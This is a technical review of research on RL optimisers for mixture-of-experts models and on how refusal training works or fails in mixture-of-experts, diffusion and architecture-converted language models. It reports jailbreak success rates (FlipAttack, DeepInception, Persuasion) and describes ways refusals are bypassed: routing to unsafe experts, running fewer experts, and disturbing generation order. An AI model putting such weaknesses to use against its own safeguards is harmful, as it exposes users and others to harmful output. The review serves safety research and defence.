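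On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 74.2 before RL. GRPO lowered the average to 71.5, GSPO raised it to 76.4, and router-aware rescaling raised it to 77.1. GRPO's failure is consistent with the other experiments. Router-aware rescaling's 0.7-point lead over GSPO is too small to show that the rescaling itself helps, especially since one of the tests has only 30 problems.

Plain GRPO is a poor choice for an MoE model in all the comparisons, but their findings differ on which repair is best, and especially on replay. Differences in batch splitting, number formats and length of training probably explain some of this. In the terms used for re-tuning, replacing GRPO with GSPO counts as redesigning, but the redesign is modest because the prompts, the reward model and the rest of the pipeline can stay as they were.

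### Whether developers still need the repairs

The problem still appears in work from the summer of 2026. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training models to write and answer peer reviews, uses GSPO because GRPO is often unstable on large MoE models. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for every RL stage of its agents, but cites stability over long tasks, not the router, as the reason. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide for people with one or a few GPUs, lists sudden jumps in the ratio and drifting routers among the faults to look for.

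Habit may account for some of this, since a team that adopts GSPO has little reason to check whether its newest model would have trained stably with GRPO. The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that a developer who updates once per batch and corrects for the software mismatch could do without any special treatment of the router. Developers who want the speed of several updates per batch still need some protection against router switches.

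### What mathematics rewards can say about alignment

Nearly all of these MoE experiments rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems. The results show that the optimiser may have to change with the architecture. Because no run rewarded or measured values or refusals, the results are not evidence that those learned on a dense model fail to carry over to an MoE model.

Some of the lesson should still apply to alignment training. The importance ratio does not depend on what earns the reward, so a router switch also distorts it when a reward model scores refusals. The damage may be smaller in practice, because refusals are usually short and a safety stage may end sooner than the runs Ma and colleagues studied, which allowed answers of up to 30,720 tokens and collapsed after 60 to 120 steps. Whether the optimiser is stable is a separate question from how the experts of an MoE model come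 to store refusals.

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of a small MoE model on answers from three different teachers (a Qwen, a DeepSeek and an OpenAI model), then gave each copy the same long, stable RL training. All three copies reached similar scores in competition mathematics. This makes it more plausible that an RL stage would have reduced Olmo Hybrid's losses in reasoning. But the reward checked only whether the final answer was correct. If the copies had also learned from their teachers to respond differently to harmful requests, the reward would not have pushed those responses closer together, and the mathematics scores would not have shown the difference.

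## Safety training in mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Even if an optimiser runs stably on a new architecture, the model may learn something different. Developers designed the usual refusal training on dense models that write from left to right, where it mostly changes how a response begins. In MoE models, the training can produce refusals in another way, and diffusion models don't have to write the beginning first. The experiments on these differences measure refusals directly, unlike most of the work on RL algorithms.

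### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

In 2025, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response, which they called shallow safety alignment. AlignBeam, which mixes only the first six tokens, relies on the same tendency. The tendency also works in the other direction, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

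Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation. They say that a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for every text $x$ in the set and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$p_{base}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \qquad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

In other words, once enough of the text is in place, the model is almost certain what comes next. (Any finite text meets this condition if $t_c$ lies beyond its end, so the idea only has content when $t_c$ is small.)

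The SFT loss for each token of the example refusal is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The loss pushes up the token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, with a force of $1-p$. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2 percent after a harmful request, but gives each later token 97 percent once the refusal has begun. The force is then 0.98 on the first token and 0.03 on each later one, about thirty times weaker. Training can therefore produce the refusal by changing only the opening, because the base model would already complete it from there. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both SFT and DPO.

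Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a milder form of the argument. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but they count values of around 0.5 as high, because the same thing can be phrased in many ways. At 0.5, the force on a later token is still half its maximum. Consistency would then make training act more strongly on the opening tokens while still affecting later ones.

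*SafeSteer* (2026) searches a model's responses for the tokens that matter most to safety. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search at first picked mainly line breaks, because the model had no refusal behaviour to detect beyond the opening of its response. When the method steered the model to keep refusing throughout a longer response, the search picked words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

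### How the router can hide unsafe experts

Nothing in this argument depends on dense layers, so it should also hold for an MoE model that generates text left to right. But the feed-forward layers, which an MoE model splits into experts, seem to matter most for refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from two safety-trained dense models into less safe models of the same architecture. They then tested the modified models on 30 AdvBench requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. Copying the feed-forward weights made the less safe model refuse 27 requests in one pair and 17 in the other, while copying the attention weights made it refuse 10 and 0. The feed-forward layers hold several times as many weights as the attention layers, which may explain some of the difference.

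A refusal in an MoE model depends on what each expert computes and on which experts the router picks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that ordinary safety training can lower its loss largely by changing the router. For example, suppose that one expert leads to a refusal 95 percent of the time and another only 5 percent of the time. If the router gives them weights $g_1$ and $g_2$, then in a simplified picture

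$$P(\text{refusal}) = 0.95\,g_1 + 0.05\,g_2$$

| State of the model | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.10 | 0.90 | 14% |
| After training that changes only the router | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% |
| The same model when a request still reaches the second expert | 0.10 | 0.90 | 14% |

The model looks much safer, but the second expert is exactly as unsafe as before.

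To test whether this happens, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE, a small open MoE model, to refuse harmful requests. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use the original model's expert choices while it read the prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses to three published kinds of jailbreak. RASA is the repair Liang and colleagues propose.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
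|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

When the old routing is restored, the fully fine-tuned model loses between half and three quarters of its improvement. It keeps the rest, so the training did correct some experts. RASA loses little, but it is an imperfect control because its training is designed to keep the routing close to the original, while full fine-tuning moves the routing five to nine times as far. Forcing the old routing therefore disturbs the fully fine-tuned model much more, and some of its loss could come from running its experts in unfamiliar combinations.

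### Repairing the experts

RASA starts from pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing. The model refuses the plain version but answers the reworded one. For expert $e$ in layer $\ell$, the method compares how often the router uses it for each version:

$$\Delta_{\ell,e} = P(\text{active}\mid\text{reworded}) - P(\text{active}\mid\text{plain})$$

Experts with a high $\Delta$ are unusually active when the model fails to refuse. RASA freezes the router and trains only these experts, about 10 to 15 percent of each layer's experts, to refuse the reworded requests. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the reworded prompts like the plain ones, by minimising the divergence between their average routing distributions. It alternates between these phases so that the model cannot learn to refuse by changing only the router or only the experts.

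The results below are for training on all three kinds of jailbreak together. For XSTest, they include only the safe prompts, so every refusal is a mistake.

| Model | Harmless responses, three jailbreaks (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47, 10, 24 | 17 | 38 | 62 | 25 |
| OLMoE with RASA | 100, 100, 98 | 24 | 42 | 71 | 27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 74 | 94 | 49 |
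| Qwen3-30B-A3B with RASA | 100, 100, 100 | 24 | 81 | 92 | 50 |

Liang and colleagues don't interpret the higher benchmark scores as real gains in capability, since the training included no general material. The drawback is over-refusal, which rose almost fivefold in the Qwen model. Over-refusal was far worse with full fine-tuning, at between 50 and 97 percent.

The best evidence that RASA changes the right experts comes from swapping weights. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' original weights, the share of harmless responses fell from 100 to 31 percent. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92 percent. Putting just the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's share of harmless responses from 10 to 74 percent.

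The repair works less broadly than the table suggests. After training on the Persuasion jailbreaks alone, the Qwen model gave harmless responses to none of the FlipAttack prompts and 6 percent of the DeepInception prompts. RASA also requires a model that already refuses the plain requests, so a new MoE base model would need other safety training first. Liang and colleagues saw the shortcut in a third model, Mixtral-8x7B, but did not test models as large as DeepSeek-V3 or make a comparison with a dense model trained on the same examples. The experiments therefore show one way safety training can go wrong in MoE models, but they do not show that it leaves these models less safe than dense ones.

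### Running fewer experts than in training

Routing can also change after training, when an operator runs fewer experts per token to save computation. This is an unusually clean test of one design setting because the weights and alignment training stay the same. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested this change on nine MoE models. Keeping about two thirds of the selected experts sped up text generation by 15 to 28 percent when the software handled eight requests at once. The next table shows results for seven of the models on 472 harmful requests, all with a jailbreak that discourages refusals.

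| Model | Harmful responses, all experts (%) | Change with fewer experts (points) | Router weights rescaled to a fixed sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6 | +18.4 | No |
| OLMoE | 24.2 | +9.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6 | +6.6 | No |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7 | +0.8 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.0 | −4.2 | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9 | −5.3 | Yes |

MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on requests without the jailbreak. The measured effect also depends on who judges the responses. Human annotators, who counted only clearly harmful answers, found a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the DeepSeek-V2-Lite rise could be due to chance.

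The last column suggests part of the cause. If a router gives four experts weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights sum to 0.8. Dropping the last expert leaves 0.7, so the experts together contribute an eighth less to the layer's output. Some models avoid this by rescaling the remaining weights to keep the sum the same. Lowering the total weight without removing any expert made all three affected models less safe. Removing experts while keeping the total weight constant made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe.

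Running fewer experts weakens safety mostly at the start of the response, which is consistent with shallow alignment. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE responses that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. Running fewer experts also shifted the model's activations at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards the values for harmless requests. Undoing that shift removed 97 percent of the first-token effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71 percent in OLMoE.

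The fix, SafeStart, runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, then the smaller number for the rest. It reduced the changes for the three affected models to −0.6, +1.3 and +0.6 points, in the order of the table, and kept at least 85 percent of the speed gain at batches of 8 and 32 requests. Potraghloo and colleagues then tested it on 889 new requests with all settings fixed in advance. Harmful responses rose by 0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.8 for OLMoE and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 21.4, 10.3 and 5.8 without the fix. SafeStart protects less when the choice between refusing and complying comes later in the response.

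### Refusals when the opening need not come first

A left-to-right model writes the first tokens of a response first, and every later token depends on them. A diffusion language model can finalize part of the middle before the opening exists, so it no longer has to write an opening refusal before the rest of the response.

Diffusion models seem to learn much the same refusals as autoregressive models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Beyond Token Positions*. When these models refuse, words such as "sorry" mostly appear within the first 8 percent of denoising steps and the first 2 to 8 percent of token positions. The chat versions gave harmful answers to only 1.3 percent (LLaDA) and 1.9 percent (Dream) of plain harmful requests.

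Wang and colleagues then separated the effect of a refusal's position from the effect of its timing. They used the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, and fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you" at one place in an otherwise masked response of 128 tokens. The refusal was always present from the first step, and only its position changed. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

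| Base model | No refusal inserted | At 1% of the response | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

An early refusal helps wherever it appears in the response, but it helps most at the beginning. Fixing a single refusal word in place made the base models safer only when done within roughly the first eight denoising steps. The chat models' harmful responses also contained signs of refusal. In LLaDA, 98 percent of them had a refusal signal at some step, but the model kept it in only 4.1 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for safe responses.

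Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how long safety training continues to affect LLaDA's predictions as a harmful response is filled in. They revealed the same harmful response to the aligned and base versions one token at a time and compared the two versions' predictions at each step. The predictions differed greatly in the earliest steps but soon became almost identical, whether the tokens were revealed from left to right, at random or in order of the model's confidence. Once part of a harmful response is in place, the aligned model is therefore not much safer than the base model.

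How often this matters depends on the order in which a diffusion model fills in its response. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, recorded this order for LLaDA over 32 steps and found that it was almost left to right, for both harmful and harmless requests. In ordinary use, an opening refusal therefore still tends to come first, and the weakness shows mainly when something disturbs that order.

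### Training a diffusion model to refuse at any position

A2D (any-order, any-step defense) changes what the model learns from harmful text. The usual training of a diffusion model masks a random share of the tokens in a response and teaches the model to restore them. A2D keeps this procedure but changes the target $y_i^*$ for each masked position $i$:

$$y_i^* = \begin{cases}\text{the end-of-text token} & \text{if the response is harmful}\\ y_i & \text{if it is safe}\end{cases}$$

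The share of masked tokens ranges from almost none to all, so the model learns to stop at any stage of writing a response. The safe examples include both refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers. Jeung and colleagues used 30,000 examples and applied the method to chat models that their developers had already aligned.

The baselines are three methods taken from left-to-right models. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only safe examples, and VRPO is a form of preference optimization adapted to diffusion models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first for plain requests and then averaged over plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak. It also gives LLaDA's average score on GSM8K and GPQA.

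| Method | LLaDA, plain requests | LLaDA, average | LLaDA-1.5, average | Dream, average | LLaDA, mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| Refusal training | 5.0 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| SFT on safe examples | 44.0 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 59.2 | 30.1 |
| VRPO | 2.5 | 21.6 | 48.6 | 22.7 | 40.5 |
| A2D | 2.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 40.6 |

Ordinary refusal training carries over only partly. It cut LLaDA's harmful answers to plain requests by two thirds but barely helped against jailbreaks. VRPO did much better on LLaDA than on LLaDA-1.5, which has the same architecture, so architecture alone doesn't determine how well a method works. VRPO also used a different dataset from the other methods, which may explain some of its advantage over refusal training.

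A2D still protected LLaDA when Jeung and colleagues changed the order in which the model generated text. Across five orders, one kind of jailbreak succeeded between 71 and 77 percent of the time without A2D and between 9 and 23 percent with it. The protection was weakest when LLaDA wrote from left to right.

A2D caused no false refusals on XSTest. On 70 long, harmless requests that look suspicious, LLaDA answered 47.1 percent with A2D and 55.7 percent without it, compared with 25.7 percent after refusal training. The probability of the end-of-text token can also be used to detect harmful requests. If the model stops whenever this probability exceeds 0.9 at the first position in the first step, it refuses harmful requests six times faster and wrongly refuses 1.6 percent of harmless ones. Users may find such a refusal less helpful than a conventional one because the model can stop without giving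 a reason.

Xie and colleagues chose another target. Their method, MOSA, uses RL to make LLaDA produce a refusal between the 20th and the 60th token. The reward takes one safe sentence $s^+$ and one harmful sentence $s^-$, finds the place in this window where each is most likely, and subtracts:

$$R = \max_k \log p(s^+ \text{ at } k) - \max_k \log p(s^- \text{ at } k)$$

Each safe sentence ends with the end-of-text token, so even a response that begins badly stays short. Training used 3,000 harmful questions and the usual drift penalty, and took about 12 minutes on two A100 GPUs. Xie and colleagues report that it substantially reduced successful attacks while preserving the model's skills.

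MOSA rests on Xie and colleagues' finding that the middle of a response matters more for safety than the opening, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results for inserted refusals. Wang and colleagues' evidence on position is stronger because they used the same sentence at each position. Xie and colleagues inserted one type of phrase at the start and a different type in the middle, so the wording changed along with the position. A2D doesn't depend on which position matters more because it trains every position.

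Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. If the signal for a refusal token persists over several steps, the method locks in that token early so that later steps can't overwrite it. They report fewer harmful responses from both LLaDA and Dream, with little loss of usefulness.

These diffusion experiments show that safety methods designed for diffusion models work better than methods borrowed from left-to-right models. They didn't include a left-to-right model trained on the same safety data, so they can't show how much safety a developer loses by switching to diffusion. Dream's developers also started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, which may have influenced the refusals Dream learned.

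### Differences between developers and recipes

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights, and did not find that models with the same type of architecture were similarly safe. The three safest were all MoE models that reason before they answer: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. But the dense models Gemma-3-27B and Ministral-3-14B did better than several large MoE models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. The paper concludes that reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more than size or architecture, and that the effect of MoE remains unclear.

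Some of their comparisons hold the architecture fixed. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, and only figures within a row are comparable.

| What changes | Test | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: Qwen3-30B-A3B, then its later Thinking version | SorryBench, with text added to encourage compliance | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Post-training: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | AdvBench, with text added to encourage compliance | 7.9 | 58.6 |
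| Mode: Qwen3-32B without and with reasoning | SorryBench | 7.0 | 21.9 |
| Architecture: Qwen3-32B (dense) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE), both without reasoning | SorryBench | 7.0 | 6.5 |

New post-training moved the scores by 15 to 51 points. The dense and MoE models from the same family differ by half a point without reasoning, but with reasoning the gap widens to 6.5 points (21.9 against 15.4) in favour of the MoE model.

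Comparisons across model families are badly confounded. OpenAI's MoE models differ from Google's dense ones in architecture, safety data, training methods and the effort each company put into safety. Release date is another confounder, because newer models are more often MoE models and several developers improved their safety training during 2025. The scoring also affects the ranking. For each dataset, Li and colleagues kept a model's worst result across several conditions. Models that can switch reasoning on and off went through the conditions in both modes, which gave them more chances to produce a bad result. For reasoning models, an unsafe passage in the reasoning also counted as a failure, even if the final answer was a refusal.

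The two Qwen3 models in the last row of the table avoid many of these problems, since one developer released both in the same generation. But they still aren't a controlled pair, because they were pretrained separately and the dense model uses all of its roughly 32 billion weights for each token, while the MoE model uses only about 3 billion.

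## Converting an already aligned model to another architecture

A developer can also convert an already aligned model to another architecture and train the result to behave like the original. If it imitates the original closely enough, it should keep the original's refusals along with its other behavior, and the developer would not have to repeat the alignment training. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek converted a base checkpoint and then ran post-training again, so that model does not show whether refusals carry over this way.

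### Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones

The usual conversion replaces attention with recurrence, which is possible because the two compute related things. An attention layer weights each earlier value $v_i$ by $\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose that some function $\phi$ makes $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$ close to that exponential. Leaving out the step that makes the weights sum to one, the layer's output is then

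$$o_t \approx \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t) = S_t\,\phi(q_t), \qquad S_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

The matrix $S_t$ does not depend on the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total instead of storing every key and value. This is linear attention, a simpler relative of Gated DeltaNet. The new layer uses queries, keys and values in the same roles, so developers can copy across the old matrices that produced them. No finite-dimensional $\phi$ reproduces the exponential exactly, so further training has to compensate for the error.

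Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, describe a method called OPAL. They converted two models with 36 layers each, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's reasoning model MiMo-7B-RL, by keeping every fourth attention layer and replacing the other 27 with Gated DeltaNet. The feed-forward layers, embeddings and output layer carried over. In the first stage they trained only the new layers, making the activations $\hat h$ at each layer $\ell$ resemble the original's activations $h$:

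$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_{\ell,t}-\hat h_{\ell,t}\right\rVert^2$$

At this point the model writes coherent text that has little to do with the prompt. The second stage trains all the weights to imitate the original's next-token probabilities on a fixed collection of texts:

$$\sum_t D_{KL}\left(p_{old}(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})\,\|\,p_{new}(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})\right)$$

The weights inherited from the original model are trained at a tenth of the learning rate used for the new layers. The next step varies by method. According to Raje and colleagues, the earlier methods RADLADS and HALO add SFT, and Zebra-Llama adds SFT and a short round of DPO. OPAL instead trains the converted model to imitate the original on answers that the converted model writes itself.

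| OPAL stage | Weights trained | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match each new layer | New layers only | Web pages, code and mathematics, in pieces of 4,000 tokens | 100 million |
| Imitate on short texts | All | The same | 600 million |
| Imitate on long texts | All | Pieces of 32,000 tokens | About 300 million |
| Imitate on the new model's own answers | All | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 2 billion |

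The whole conversion took about 3 billion tokens and ran on three or four GPUs. For comparison, Olmo Hybrid's first pretraining phase alone used 5.5 trillion tokens.

In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed attention altogether. They first trained a small network to serve as $\phi$ by maximizing the cosine similarity between each linear attention block's output and the original block's output. They then built a Mamba layer that initially computes the same function as the linear attention layer, and trained the model further. After training on 10 billion tokens in total, a converted Pythia-1B reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the converted model gives the correct next token about 1 percent less probability on average. It does worse on tasks that require recalling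 something from the prompt. Pythia is a base model, so the experiment did not test whether alignment carries over.

*Distill-then-Replace* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses less compute because it doesn't train the whole converted model to imitate the original. The researchers trained a linear substitute for every attention layer on about 100 million tokens with a single GPU. They then swapped in one substitute at a time, always choosing the layer whose replacement gave the best score on one target task, and stopped when the score fell below a limit. In 132 of 162 combinations of model, layer type and task, the best hybrid did about as well as the original or better. However, the best hybrids for GSM8K replaced only one to three of the 28 or 32 attention layers, and no task's best hybrid replaced more than 13.

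### What converted models keep

Raje and colleagues compared their two conversions with models from four earlier methods. The table shows the percentage of the original model's average score that each converted model kept. The first column of scores covers six short multiple-choice tests of common sense and knowledge. For retrieval, the model must find numbers hidden in filler text of up to 32,000 tokens.

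| Converted model | Original model | Short tests | Retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B (RADLADS) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.3 | 0.1 | 21.6 |
| Llamba-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 99.6 | 0.8 | 47.0 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.8 | 68.0 | 59.9 |
| HypeNet-5B (HALO) | Qwen3-4B | 94.4 | 58.0 | 10.9 |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B | 86.9 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| OPAL-MiMo | MiMo-7B-RL | 93.7 | 100.7 | 93.4 |

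On short tests, the four earlier conversions in the table kept at least 94 percent of the original model's average score. But some losses on MMLU were much larger. Llamba-3B fell from 60.7 to 50.1 and HypeNet-5B from 70.1 to 52.4, while scores on easier common-sense tests barely changed.

Performance on retrieval and mathematics fell far more. HypeNet-5B found a single hidden number about nine times in ten, but when the text contained several and the question asked for one of them, it was right only about a third of the time. Similar items can become hard to tell apart in a recurrent layer's fixed-size state.

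In mathematics, the problem is that answers are long. Suppose a converted model has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of making an error it can't recover from. It would avoid such an error in 95 percent of 500-token answers, but in only 37 percent of answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Raje and colleagues saw long answers from conventionally converted models collapse into repetition or unrelated prose. Imitation training on fixed texts does little to prevent this, because those texts never contain the converted model's own errors.

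### Imitation on the converted model's own answers

OPAL's last stage addresses this directly. The converted model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the frozen original computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that answer. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} D_{KL}\left(p_{new}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{old}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

where $H$ is the length of the answer. If the converted model has made a mistake, the original's probabilities show how it would continue from there. Answers are limited to 512 tokens at first, since an early version soon goes astray, and the limit doubles whenever the divergence stops improving, up to 32,000 tokens. The prompts come from mathematics collections, a set of general instructions called Dolly-15K, and synthetic retrieval tasks.

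To measure what the model's own answers contribute, Raje and colleagues trained the converted Qwen model on three kinds of text for 400 million tokens each:

| Text used for imitation | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The converted model's own answers | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| The original model's answers | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Existing text from the datasets | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |

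The original model's answers were hardly better than existing text, which suggests that who wrote the text matters more than how good it is. The comparison probably also changes the direction in which the divergence is measured, because the controls follow the earlier imitation stage, which uses the opposite direction.

After 2 billion tokens of training, the converted Qwen model scored 92.0 on MATH-500, compared with 96.4 for the original, and 52.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 73.8. The converted MiMo model scored 93.8 on MATH-500, compared with 97.0 for its original, and 65.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 73.3. The AIME scores were still rising when training stopped. They are also rather uncertain, since Raje and colleagues report 59.6 for the same MiMo conversion in another comparison. Retrieval scores varied by task, which the average doesn't show. The converted MiMo model beat the original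 when a question asked for several numbers at once, but scored 83.8 to the original's 92.8 when it had to pick the right number among several in 32,000 tokens.

With eight attempts per problem, the converted MiMo model solved as many AIME 2024 problems as the original. It still has the ability but is less reliable. Lower reliability matters less in mathematics, where someone can try again and check the answer, than it would for refusals, where a single failure can cause harm.

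OPAL-Qwen3 did worst of the models in the table on the short tests, keeping 86.9 percent of the original's average, perhaps because the last stage concentrated on mathematics and retrieval. Raje and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off in favour of the long-text abilities that people build hybrids for. Conversion may also weaken any other behaviour that the training prompts leave out.

### Converted models that barely use their new layers

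A high score after conversion doesn't prove that the model is using its new layers. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) examined LoLCATs, a method that combines two mechanisms inside each layer: ordinary attention for a window of recent tokens (64 in their own runs) and linear attention for everything earlier. They switched off each mechanism in turn and measured average accuracy on six short tests, where guessing would score about 33 percent. For Llama-3.1, they used a converted checkpoint released by the method's developers.

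| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Converted, both mechanisms | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window attention only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| No attention at all | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Removing the linear attention lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and in two of the three models accuracy rose slightly. Linear attention alone did no better than guessing. In effect, the converted models had a short memory and made little or no use of their linear attention.

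The training loss allows this because it requires the two mechanisms together to reproduce the old layer's output. The window attention is already close to the old layer when training starts, so the linear part has little to learn. When Benfeghoul and colleagues instead trained the linear attention to match the old output by itself, its accuracy in Mistral-7B reached 47.2 percent after this first stage, compared with 35.4 percent when they trained the mixture. One remedy they propose is to switch off the window attention at random during training. Their tests may exaggerate the imbalance, because a short question can fit almost entirely into the window, leaving little for the linear part to process.

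A short safety test would have the same weakness. A plain harmful request is often under 64 tokens long, and the model usually settles on a refusal in its first few tokens. The linear attention might therefore process none of the text the refusal depends on. If the model refused every request, a tester might conclude that refusals had survived the change to linear attention, even though the test had covered only the old attention. A tester could repeat the test with each mechanism switched off in turn, and put some of the harmful requests at the beginning of a long conversation.

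OPAL's new layers contain no window attention to rely on, so they can't fail in quite this way. The model could still rely too heavily on its nine remaining attention layers, and switching off the recurrent layers would help show whether it does.

### Conversion to a diffusion model

Turning a left-to-right model into a diffusion model changes the order of generation more than it changes the layers. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, started from Qwen3 models and changed only which tokens attention can see, so that each position could draw on the text on both sides. They then trained the model to restore masked tokens. Meanwhile, a frozen copy of the original read the same text without masks, and a second term in the loss kept the new model's activations pointing in the same direction as the copy's:

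$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{masked}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(1-\cos\left(h^{new}_\ell,\,h^{old}_\ell\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, the cosine is averaged over tokens, and $\lambda$ is 10. Peng and colleagues call this "representation alignment", which is unrelated to alignment training.

The second term improved results on HumanEval, a programming test. After 200,000 training steps, the model with 0.6 billion weights solved 31.0 percent of the problems in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 24.9 percent without the term. At 1.7 billion weights, the figures were 40.5 and 31.1 percent. Training repeatedly on a random sample of 0.8 billion tokens gave better results than training for the same number of steps on the full 50 billion, so the conversion doesn't seem to need much data. Freezing the embeddings and feed-forward layers made training up to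 twice as fast and slightly improved the score.

These gains are relative to a conversion without the extra term, so they don't measure how much ability the original Qwen3 models lost in conversion. The comparison with other diffusion models depends on the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the converted model with 4 billion weights solved 61.6 percent of HumanEval, slightly more than the larger Dream's 59.2 percent. With one attempt, it solved only 30.5 percent, compared with Dream's 56.7 percent.

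The training data were code-focused instruction examples, and the scores are for code. The frozen feed-forward layers are still relevant to alignment because Zong and colleagues found that copying feed-forward weights transferred more refusals than copying attention weights. Freezing these layers while converting a model to diffusion keeps them exactly as alignment training left them. But they would receive different inputs from the altered attention, and the model would no longer have to write the opening of a refusal first, so it might not refuse as it did before.

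### Why refusals might or might not survive

The results of these conversions cover common sense, knowledge, retrieval, mathematics and code. They include no measurements of refusal, honesty or over-refusal before and after conversion, even though many of the original models were aligned chat models, so the effect on alignment can only be inferred.

There are some reasons to expect alignment to survive the conversion. Most of the weights carry over, including the feed-forward layers. The new model also imitates an original that is already aligned, and the original's token probabilities contain more information than its finished answers. Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can pick up another model's traits by imitating it on text unrelated to those traits, if the two share a starting point. A converted model partly meets this condition because it inherits most of its weights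 from the original, although the theory behind the effect assumes an unchanged architecture.

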